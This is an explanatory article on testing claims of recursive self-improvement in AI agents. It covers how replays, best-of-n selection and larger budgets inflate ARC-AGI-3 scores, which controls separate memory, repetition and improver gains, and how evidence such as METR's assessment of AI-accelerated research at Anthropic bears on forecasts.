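Schema, another harness for ARC-AGI-3, scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to an announcement that westurner quoted on the forum Hacker News. Both results use a fixed rule for replaying games. Opus 4.8 plays every game first. If it scores below 80 on a game, Fable 5 replays it, and the higher score counts. In the other version, GPT-5.6 Sol also makes the second attempt, at a higher effort level.

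This rule has two advantages that an agent facing a new game would not have. It uses the score, which ARC-AGI-3 does not show to the agent during play, and it restarts the action count for the second attempt. If the baseline for a level is 100 actions and the two attempts take 300 and 100, the second attempt alone scores 100%, while counting all 400 actions would give 6.25%. One can still defend the rule as sensible, because businesses also pass difficult work to a more capable and expensive model.

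The rule would raise scores even if the second model were no better than the first. Suppose that on every game an agent has a 70% chance of scoring 100 and a 30% chance of scoring 40. Its average is 82. If developers rerun only the games that scored 40, the chance of ending with 100 rises to 91%, and the average becomes

0.91 × 100 + 0.09 × 40 = 94.6

The agent seems to have gained 12.6 points. In this example, the gain is the same whether the developers keep the higher score or always take the second one, because repeating only the bad games is already a form of selection. Nobody can separate this effect from the contribution of the stronger model or setting using only Schema's published totals.

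The same happens when developers run an agent several times and publish the best run. If scores vary around an average μ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the expected best of n independent runs is

E[best of n] = μ + cₙσ, with cₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. For two runs, c₂ is 1/√π, or about 0.564. With noise of 10 points, selection alone has this effect:

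| Number of equal runs | Expected best score above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |

A developer who compares one run of an old agent with the best of ten runs of an identical new one will, on average, report a gain of about 15 points. The effect is smaller near the maximum score, because lucky runs can't score far above the average.

Selecting the best attempt at each game, as Schema does, inflates a score much more than selecting the best whole run. Suppose there are 25 games and each game's score has independent noise of 10 points. Good and bad luck largely cancel when the scores are averaged, so a whole run's average has noise of 10/√25 = 2 points. Taking the best of five whole runs then raises the score by about 2.3 points on average, while taking the best of five attempts at each game raises it by about 11.6.

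Choosing between settings can also raise scores. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI described such changes as normal checking before publication. The figures are close to ARC Prize's results at max and high effort, so OpenAI may just have switched from one setting to the other. The change is also less than the 1.8 points that a single game among the 55 semi-private ones can be worth. Scores of 98.4%, 99.9%, 98.4% and 98.6% at four effort levels give no sign that high effort is really the best.

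Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes routine, TNW reports, and suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published score. Readers would then see which conditions produced each score, whether the revision was an honest correction or a selected result.

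### Few runs and larger budgets

Even without selection, comparing two single runs is unreliable when scores are noisy. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or 14.1 points. The second of two identical agents will then score at least 10 points higher than the first in about 24% of comparisons. Averaging five runs of each agent reduces this to about 6%.

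Smaller claimed improvements need more runs to confirm. Gemini's rise of 59 points in Agno's test is far too large to be noise of this kind, but noise could explain the difference of about 2 points between GPT-5.6's cold and warm runs, especially with only one cold run. Repeated runs should use different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so that they don't reproduce the same lucky sequence.

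Allowing more attempts in each generation can produce a curve that looks even more like self-improvement. Suppose an agent never learns and solves a level in 20% of independent attempts. Its developers allow one attempt in the first generation and then double the number each generation.

| Generation | Attempts allowed | Chance of solving the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 4 | 59% |
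| 4 | 8 | 83% |

The gains are 16, 23 and 24 points, so progress seems to accelerate even though the agent doesn't change. In Karten and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models also scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 as they spent more tokens, while other models stopped improving early. A score is therefore incomplete without the budget used to reach it.

A developer can also raise a score without changing the agent by removing a limit on actions. ARC Prize stops an agent that uses more than five times the human baseline on a level, and the agent then loses the chance to play later levels, which carry more weight. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow level would earn at most 4% anyway, but this doesn't count the later levels. In a six-level game, an agent that needs six times the baseline on level 2 and matches the baseline on every other level would score 4.8%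 with the limit and 90.7% without it, though few agents will be this uneven.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) addresses the budget problem by comparing three versions of VISTA on the public games. In the first, the harness stays fixed while the agent keeps making attempts. In the second, the agent can also revise its memory, and in the third it can also revise its skills, tools and other parts of the harness. If all three have the same budget, the first version shows how much improvement comes from extra attempts alone, and only a higher score is evidence that the agent's changes to its harness helped.

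## Tests to run before accepting a claim

A comparison at equal budgets can rule out extra attempts as the cause of a higher score, but other causes need their own tests. The table lists eight tests, roughly in increasing order of the resources they need. The first is a record, and each of the others varies one thing while holding the rest fixed.

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Explanation it can rule out |
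|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record of every change | Nothing. Developers log each edit to weights, memory, harness and improver, and who made it | – | An unreported human repair |
| 2. Reset | Context and memory, which developers clear | Weights, final harness, game | A change to the model, harness or game |
| 3. No-memory control | Whether anything survives an episode | Model, harness, instance, total budget | Repetition or a larger budget |
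| 4. Memory transfer | The live context, which a fresh copy lacks | Saved memory, instance, budget | A gain that exists only in the running context |
| 5. Reshuffled instances | Layout, names and positions | Rules, difficulty, saved memory | Memorised facts about one instance |
| 6. Held-out games | The game and its rules | Agent, saved memory, budget | Knowledge that helps in only one game |
| 7. Improver comparison | The improver | Starting agent, practice games, budget | A better player with an equally good improver |
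| 8. Repeated generations | Random seeds | Starting state, budget, stopping rule | One lucky run or a well-chosen endpoint |

### An invented agent

In this invented example, an agent plays one instance of a puzzle game with hidden rules, scored from 0 to 100. Its weights are fixed. After each episode it writes notes, and it can also rewrite its note-taking instructions, which are part of its improver. Its first episode scores 20. After 20 episodes of practice, the developers run three more, take the best score, which is 60, and announce recursive self-improvement. The harness has never cleared the agent's context.

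Their record of changes lists one human edit, a repair to the screen reader after episode 6. They clear the context, the notes and the rewritten instructions, then run the agent for one episode with the repaired screen reader. The agent scores 20 again, so neither the repair nor an unannounced change to the model explains the gain.

The record should include the repairs people make, as a robotics project described by Chen and colleagues shows. The project's loop accepted a change only after the change passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds, and people repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted. A reader who saw only the list of accepted changes would have inferred steady, independent progress.

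Next, the developers repeat the whole series but erase everything after each episode. The best of this control's last three episodes scores 30.

A no-memory control should have the same total budget as the agent and episodes of the same length. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, a benchmark for robot agents that learn from experience, compared one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long. On the hardest simulated tasks, the three short sessions did better for two models, by 1.6 and 2.8 points. For the other three models they did worse, by 5 to 24 points, because a short session usually ended before the model's first success. A no-memory control with very short episodes would therefore make memory look more useful than it is.

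The developers then copy the saved notes into a new agent with an empty context. Its best score in three episodes on the original instance is 58, so nearly all of the gain remains without the live context.

This test can also separate the value of saved notes in general from the value of the notes a particular agent writes. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 46.9% of tasks with no saved library of skills and notes, 42.4% with its own library, and 60.6% with another model's. A developer who tested only the model's own library might have concluded that saved experience could not help the model.

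### Splitting the gain of 40 points

Finally, the developers test the fresh copy on an instance with the same rules but a different layout, and it scores 40. They can now use the scores to divide the gain into four parts.

| Comparison | Difference | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| No-memory control and first episode | 30 − 20 = 10 | Repetition or a larger budget |
| Fresh copy on the reshuffled instance and no-memory control | 40 − 30 = 10 | Reusable rules |
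| Fresh copy on the original and on the reshuffled instance | 58 − 40 = 18 | Facts about the original instance |
| Live agent and fresh copy | 60 − 58 = 2 | Live context |

This split holds only if the fresh copy and the live agent have the same budget as the control, here the best of three episodes, and the two instances are equally hard. The developers can check the difficulty by running the no-memory control on the reshuffled instance. If the control scored 38 there instead of 30, reusable rules would account for only 2 points and facts about the original instance for 26.

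The last assumption is that each cause adds the same number of points whichever other causes are present. Suppose the fresh copy scores 56 on the original instance with one episode and 58 with the best of three. The larger budget then adds 2 points for an agent with notes, but it added 10 for an agent without them. Both figures are correct, because good notes leave less for extra attempts to add. Developers should report the order in which they removed the causes and, if possible, try another order. Wang and colleagues similarly split the advantage of an agent with a library over the best of three short sessions into the sum of a term for one long session and a term for the inherited library.

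Noise also limits how finely you can divide a gain into parts. Suppose each score averages ten independent runs and has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% margin of error of about 5.5. The parts of 10, 10 and 18 points are clearly above zero, but the 2 points for live context could easily be due to chance.

The shares also depend as much on the harness as on the model. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on games whose instances could either repeat or change. In the OpenCode harness, it improved by 3.72 points per episode on repeated instances and 1.78 on changing ones. In OpenAI's Codex harness, it improved by 2.51 on repeated instances and 2.71 on changing ones.

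### The new game and the improver

On a game that neither the agent nor its developers have seen, the saved notes add 1 point, well within the noise. The agent has learned about one game, but this test gives no evidence that it has learned about games in general.

A held-out game can provide only one unbiased test, because once developers edit the agent in response to the result, the game has become practice material. Tang and colleagues account for this in their analysis of lesson testing by assuming that a system narrows a lesson on one set of cases and makes its final decision on a fresh set.

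To compare the improvers, the developers remove facts about the first game from the original and rewritten note-taking instructions, then give each set to a separate copy of the starting agent. Each copy practises on the same new games for 20 episodes. The copy with the original instructions gains 18 points and the copy with the rewritten instructions gains 19, each with a standard error of 4.

The difference is 1 point, and its standard error is

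√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

The 95% interval runs from about −10 to 12. The rewritten instructions may be much better, much worse or no different.

The evidence supports cross-episode learning but not recursion. With fixed weights and a matched budget, the saved notes raised the score of a fresh copy of the agent by 28 points on the original instance and 10 on a reshuffled one. The agent also modified its own improver, but the only test of whether this made it better at producing further improvements was inconclusive.

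A comparison of two improvers can mislead if they start from different agents, even when those agents have the same score. Chen and colleagues give an example in which agents A and B both score zero, and any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. Testing the old improver on A and the new one on B would show an advantage of 0.7 for the new one, but the difference would come entirely from the starting agents.

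The second is a positive difference between two harmful improvers. If the original improver lowers the score by 6 points and the changed one lowers it by 2, the changed improver is 4 points better but still makes every agent worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore requires the changed improver both to raise the score and to outperform the original.

Researchers have run comparisons of this form with clearer results. The MetaRSI team made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with the updated improver, on the same budget. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 4.9 points with the original and 7.2 with the updated one. This 2.3-point difference is stronger evidence if such gains vary little between runs. A result may also hold for only some models. STOP, an earlier system that rewrites its own improver, produced a better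 improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

### Repeated generations and stopping rules

Evidence that improvement continues has to cover several generations, and each independent run has to restart from the same initial state with empty memory. Replaying the final agent with new seeds measures only how much that one agent's score varies. In Chen and colleagues' census, 20 of the 90 studies that described their own system as recursively self-improving evaluated two or more reruns of the whole self-improvement loop.

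Developers also need to decide before the first run when they will stop. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one. A developer who stops at the peak therefore reports a rise, even if the same process would have shown a fall had it continued.

A loop that never improves anything will seem to make progress if it keeps every new version with a higher score. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 99 proposed changes are all exactly as good as the original and their scores differ only because of noise, the loop accepts 4.2 changes on average, and its best score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. So the seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted out of 99 would be weak evidence of progress on their own. Developers can measure this effect in their own system by running the loop with shuffled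 feedback.

A stricter acceptance rule reduces the risk of accepting a worse version by chance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a rule that works like a betting account. The account starts at 1. Before each validation task, the system stakes part of it on the new version, and the account grows if that version does well enough against the old one. If the new version is unacceptably worse, the account's expected value never exceeds 1, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The system can therefore check the account after every task and accept the change as soon as the account reaches the threshold, without raising the error rate. TRUST sets the threshold for each round by dividing a fixed error budget among all the rounds.

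On question-answering and programming tasks, 45.59% of the changes that a simple higher-score rule accepted were worse than the version they replaced, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST's guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same validation tasks inflates scores, and developers cannot check this assumption directly.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee: with a chosen probability, every accepted change in the run is a real improvement. A system this strict also rejects more changes that would have helped a little. Gao and colleagues found that TRUST reached higher final scores than the stricter statistical rules they tested. These rules are for deciding whether to keep a change to the agent, and they do not test whether the improver got better.

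### Small effects and few runs

The invented improver comparison had five runs per improver, so a standard error of 4 points means that single runs have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The table shows how often such a test would detect a real advantage at the usual 5% significance threshold, using a normal approximation.

| True advantage of the changed improver | Chance of detecting it with 5 runs each | Runs each for an 80% chance |
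|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 14% | about 50 |
| 10 points | 42% | 13 |
| 15 points | 76% | 6 |

The test would miss a real advantage of 5 points about six times in seven, so "we found no significant difference" would be a poor reason to conclude that the improver had not changed. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues warn against this reading in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) and recommend reporting intervals instead of a verdict of significant or not. Readers can see from an interval of −10 to 12 that the test could not settle the question, whereas an interval of −1 to 2 would show that any advantage is small.

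"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting a confidence interval with an agent's overall score. The paper trained five game-playing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked what a researcher with only a few runs would have concluded. It computes the interval by resampling the runs separately for each game, recalculating the overall score, repeating this many times, and taking the middle 95% of the results. These intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but reliable with about ten.

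Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all scores and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. But when comparing improvers, it could leave out most of the gains from a changed improver that helps a lot on a few games. They also advise publishing the score of every run, which keeps those gains visible.

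Besides adding runs, developers can make a small effect easier to detect by pairing runs, so that both improvers work on the same starting agents, games and seeds. If the paired gains have a correlation of 0.75, 13 pairs are as informative as 50 unpaired runs of each improver. Developers can also choose games of medium difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an inherited library added an average of 12.0 points where the model succeeded on 30% to 80% of tasks without it, but 3.0 below that range and 0.9 above it.

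Comparing improvers from distant generations also helps. Suppose the original improver produces a gain of 18 points, and each generation makes the improver 5% better. After one generation the gain would be 18.9 points, a difference too small for any practical test to detect. After 20 generations it would be 47.8, if the game leaves that much room, and five runs of each improver would be more than enough to detect the difference. A developer who tests only neighbouring generations could miss an effect of great practical importance.

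### Costs and closed models

In the invented example, 50 runs for each improver would take 2,000 practice episodes, a hundred times as many as the run behind the original announcement used. Real tests are expensive too. The SEAR experiments used more than four years of agent runtime, and Srikanth and colleagues could not resolve their improver comparison because more runs would have cost too much.

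The testing budget is best spent in stages. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* suggests screening new learning procedures in simulation and saving trials on real robots for the few that survive. For a game agent, the record, the reset and the no-memory control need only the original game and will expose many weak claims. A small pilot of the improver comparison can then show how noisy the gains are and how many runs a full test needs. Developers who cannot afford a full test can make the narrower claim that their agent reliably learns a new game from its own notes, which is useful whether or not its improver changed and doesn't require an improver comparison to support.

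With closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's servers, researchers can delete the notes in their own harness, but they cannot inspect the weights or confirm that the company has kept nothing from earlier sessions. They can still reset the agent and measure its score. If the score returns to its original level, hidden state is probably not contributing much. Alternating between runs of the agent and runs of its control, instead of finishing all of one first, prevents an unannounced model update from affecting only one of them.

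A test may become impossible if the provider retires the model, which is why Wang and colleagues completed only 58 of 105 tasks in one condition. Outsiders can compare two versions of written instructions even when the model is closed, because instructions are easy to copy to another agent. If the change is in the weights, outsiders need access to both versions, which only the company can provide. Until it does, the company's own report is the only evidence that the new version is a better improver.

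### Wording that the results justify

The invented agent belongs in the fifth row of the table for what it learned and in the eighth for its rewritten instructions. Every row, except where the result is inconclusive, assumes that the runs were independent and the difference was larger than the noise.

| Pattern of results | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|
| The starting agent scores just as high on the final harness | "Our engineers improved the harness" |
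| The no-memory control rises as much as the agent | "The agent scores higher with more attempts" |
| The live agent beats the control, but a fresh copy with the saved memory does not | "The agent adapts while its context lasts" |
| The fresh copy beats the control on the original instance only | "The agent remembers this instance across episodes" |
| The fresh copy also beats the control on reshuffled instances, but not on held-out games | "The agent learns rules of this game across episodes" |
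| The saved memory also helps on held-out games | "The agent learns across episodes, and some of it transfers to new games" |
| New weights beat the old ones with empty context and memory | "Training improved the agent's weights" |
| The agent changed its improver, and the improver comparison is inconclusive | "The agent modified its improver, and we do not know whether this helped" |
| The agent changed its improver, which then produces a positive and larger gain from the same starting agent at the same budget | "The agent improved its improver on these games", one step of recursive self-improvement |
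| The improver's advantage grows over a fixed number of generations in independent runs, with all costs reported | "Recursive self-improvement compounded over this number of generations" |

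## What a confirmed result in games would mean for AI forecasts

How far a result should move a forecast depends on how likely the same result would be if the forecast were wrong. In this invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a game-playing agent has improved its own improver. The developers then publish a rising score curve. Such a curve is 90% likely if the improver got better. But notes, extra attempts and harness repairs also raise scores, so it is 80% likely even if the improver stayed the same. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

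(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%

The curve changes the forecaster's probability by about one percentage point. Passing an improver comparison can change it much more, because an unchanged improver rarely passes. Each row of the table is calculated separately, from a starting probability of 10%.

| Evidence | Chance if the improver got better | Chance if it did not | New probability |
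|---|---|---|---|
| Rising score curve | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Passed improver comparison | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Failed improver comparison | 40% | 95% | 4% |
| At least one pass in ten comparisons | Nearly 100% | 40% | 22% |

A real improvement passes only 60% of the time here because small tests often miss real effects. The last row applies if the developers ran ten independent comparisons and published only a pass. An unchanged improver then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least once, so the published pass is much weaker evidence. A pass is also weaker evidence if the forecaster suspects that the two improvers had unequal budgets. If she therefore raises an unchanged improver's chance of passing a single test from 5% to 20%, one pass raises her estimate only to 25%.

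Even the 57% probability applies only to one agent on one set of games. A forecast about AI progress also depends on whether such improvements build on each other and whether they extend to AI research.

### When gains compound

An improver can get better in every generation while progress slows down, because the easy improvements run out. Let g be the gain in the first generation, and let each later gain be r times the one before. After n generations the total is

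g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

or simply ng if r is 1. With a first gain of 10 points, small differences in r lead to very different results.

| r | First three gains | Total after 3 generations | Total after 10 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 17.5 | 20 | The total stays just under 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 100 | Each generation adds 10 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4 | 36.4 | 260 | Each generation adds more than the last |

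If a game's score is capped at 100, developers have only a few generations in which to distinguish r = 1.2 from r = 1. Suppose two agents start at zero and each gain 10 points in the first generation. The agent with r = 1.2 passes 99 after six generations and has less than one point left to gain, while the agent with r = 1 reaches 100 after ten. After three generations, their scores are only 6.4 points apart.

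A better measure would be the number of practice episodes an improver needs to bring the same starting agent to a fixed score on new games. If each generation of improver needs a sixth fewer episodes than the last, the number falls from 100 to about 16 after ten generations, a decline within the range the curve can show.

Fast progress is not evidence of compounding. If each generation's gain is r times the previous one, a process with a first gain of 30 and r = 0.9 gains more in each of its first four generations than one with a first gain of 10 and r = 1.2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about AI research with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound when this number is above 1, but progress can also be rapid below 1, and a system can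 pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

The value of r can also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end when AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold improvement to the same process lowers the total only to 50.5. Someone who measured r during the first improvement would greatly overestimate the gain from the second.

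### What games have that research often lacks

In most games, an agent finds out within seconds or minutes whether an attempt worked, and a program computes the score. An experiment in AI research may occupy expensive chips for days and still be inconclusive. Some research does resemble a game, such as making a program run faster or lowering a training loss. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to verify than with work such as designing new network architectures, where checking an idea takes far more.

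In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on research that has no ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who had written the papers then graded what the agent wrote.

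The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, but dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

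Games exercise some of the missing skills. ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted actions, and a player who can't abandon a failing plan will finish few levels. But games give little practice in judging whether a question has been answered, because the level ends once the player solves it. An agent could therefore become much better at improving game players and still write papers that its own reviewers reject.

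Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. A repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness had similar problems, so they were probably not specific to one model or harness. Newer models may do better.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasters have evidence about research that doesn't come from games. The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

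Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges that, overall, the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

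*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists two more reasons METR gives for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better.

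METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, with other causes more important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add together, then without AI assistance Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

Outsiders cannot check this attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speedup could help others speed up too. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR takes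 no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's judgement deserves weight, but the public cannot verify much of it.

### Why the figures disagree

Several other figures exist, including one that Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives as his own opinion. They differ partly because they measure different things.

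| Figure | What it describes | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Rise in Anthropic's index since October 2025 compared with before, including unreleased models | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| 1.7 times | Acceleration before the newest unreleased models were added | Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, according to Infobae |
| At least 1.5 times | Speedup estimated about six weeks before METR's report | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, according to Mowshowitz |
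| 26%, up from under 1% in February | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "led" in August 2026 | Anthropic's R&D Automation Index |
| About 12 times | Employees' estimates of their own productivity gain | Informal polls at Anthropic |
| More than 2 times | Gain in a researcher's output from coding agents | Kwa, from the amount of code merged |

The unreleased models help show whether the acceleration is continuing. Mowshowitz points out that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

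The R&D Automation Index instead measures the percentage of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude even when people supervise it, and used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. But the percentage has a maximum, like a game score, and it could rise without the research going any faster.

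Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's figure for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they described themselves as about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Still, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why individual researchers might have to speed up far more than the company does. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

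1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside training compute. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, the required speedup is the square of the first figure, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times in all.

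The result is close to the employees' 12, but it depends heavily on the second step. If algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers must work 6.25 times as fast if the two inputs matter equally, but only about 4 times as fast if labour accounts for two-thirds. Kwa's estimate also assumes that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but a coding agent may write twenty lines where a person would have written ten. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

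Cunningham and colleagues seem to contradict METR. In September they concluded that the feedback is probably too weak for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, allowing for ideas that get harder to find;
- how much more capable AI systems add to that effort;
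- how much better algorithms add to capability.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. On a scale where each point is the same percentage gain in efficiency, this matches r > 1. The team estimate that the product passes 1 if each additional point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the gains engineers report. At that rate, with the other quantities unchanged, the product would be about 0.6.

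The two findings can both be true. METR measured a speedup at a company whose computing power also kept growing, and the pace can double because of feedback that would fade if that growth stopped. The studies also cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think the 9% is rising. METR saw no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and is not confident. Cotra's headline warning of superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding, which one year of faster progress can't establish.

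The rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues don't conflict with METR's finding either. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research instead of contributing on its own. An agent that does a week's engineering in a day can greatly speed up a researcher who chooses the question and knows when the answer is good enough.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the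 catastrophic risk from them was low.

Accounts of what Anthropic told investors differ depending on which version of its share-offering filing they cite. Cotra quotes the early November version, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that cites Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic treats the threshold as already met in the 10 November version. The article is a second-hand account of legal wording, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, so anyone relying on the claim should quote the filing itself. Because the threshold includes expected progress, meeting it would not prove that the pace had already doubled or that Claude can improve itself without people.

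### Early warning or separate skill

A confirmed game result could plausibly be early evidence of a general ability. Keeping records of experiments, changing one thing at a time and discarding misleading lessons are useful well beyond games. In Hyperagents, the meta agent's skill transferred from paper review and robot reward design to mathematics grading. The same language model can also both play games and edit training code. Tests over many generations cost less in games than in AI research, so if compounding is possible, it may be easier to detect in games first.

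One argument against applying a result in games to AI forecasts is that games give quick results and clear scores, which much research lacks. Skill at games has also been narrow before. AlphaZero, for example, needed a separate network for each board game. Even a system much better at making improvements might speed up only work that was already easy to check, as in the example where AI made one process ten times as efficient but the other still used 50 units.

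The disagreement is about how surprising a game result would be if research were not about to accelerate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research by 2030, and thinks a passed improver comparison in games is 50% likely if the acceleration is coming. A pass raises her forecast to 68% if she thinks it is only 10% likely otherwise, but to just 35% if she thinks it is 40% likely otherwise.

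The smaller update seems closer to right for now. Language models already do well on many tasks with clear scores, and a changed improver has passed a comparison outside games. Another pass in a game would therefore not be very surprising, even if research automation stalled. METR's assessment, though partly redacted, concerns the process being forecast.

A transfer experiment could justify a larger change to AI forecasts. Researchers would let an agent revise its improver on games, then run an improver comparison with a research agent as the starting agent. They would need some tasks with automatic scores and some open questions graded by experts. If the revised improver had an advantage only on the automatically scored tasks, that would suggest the agent had become better at optimisation. An advantage on both would be good evidence that the agent had learned something from games about doing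 research.
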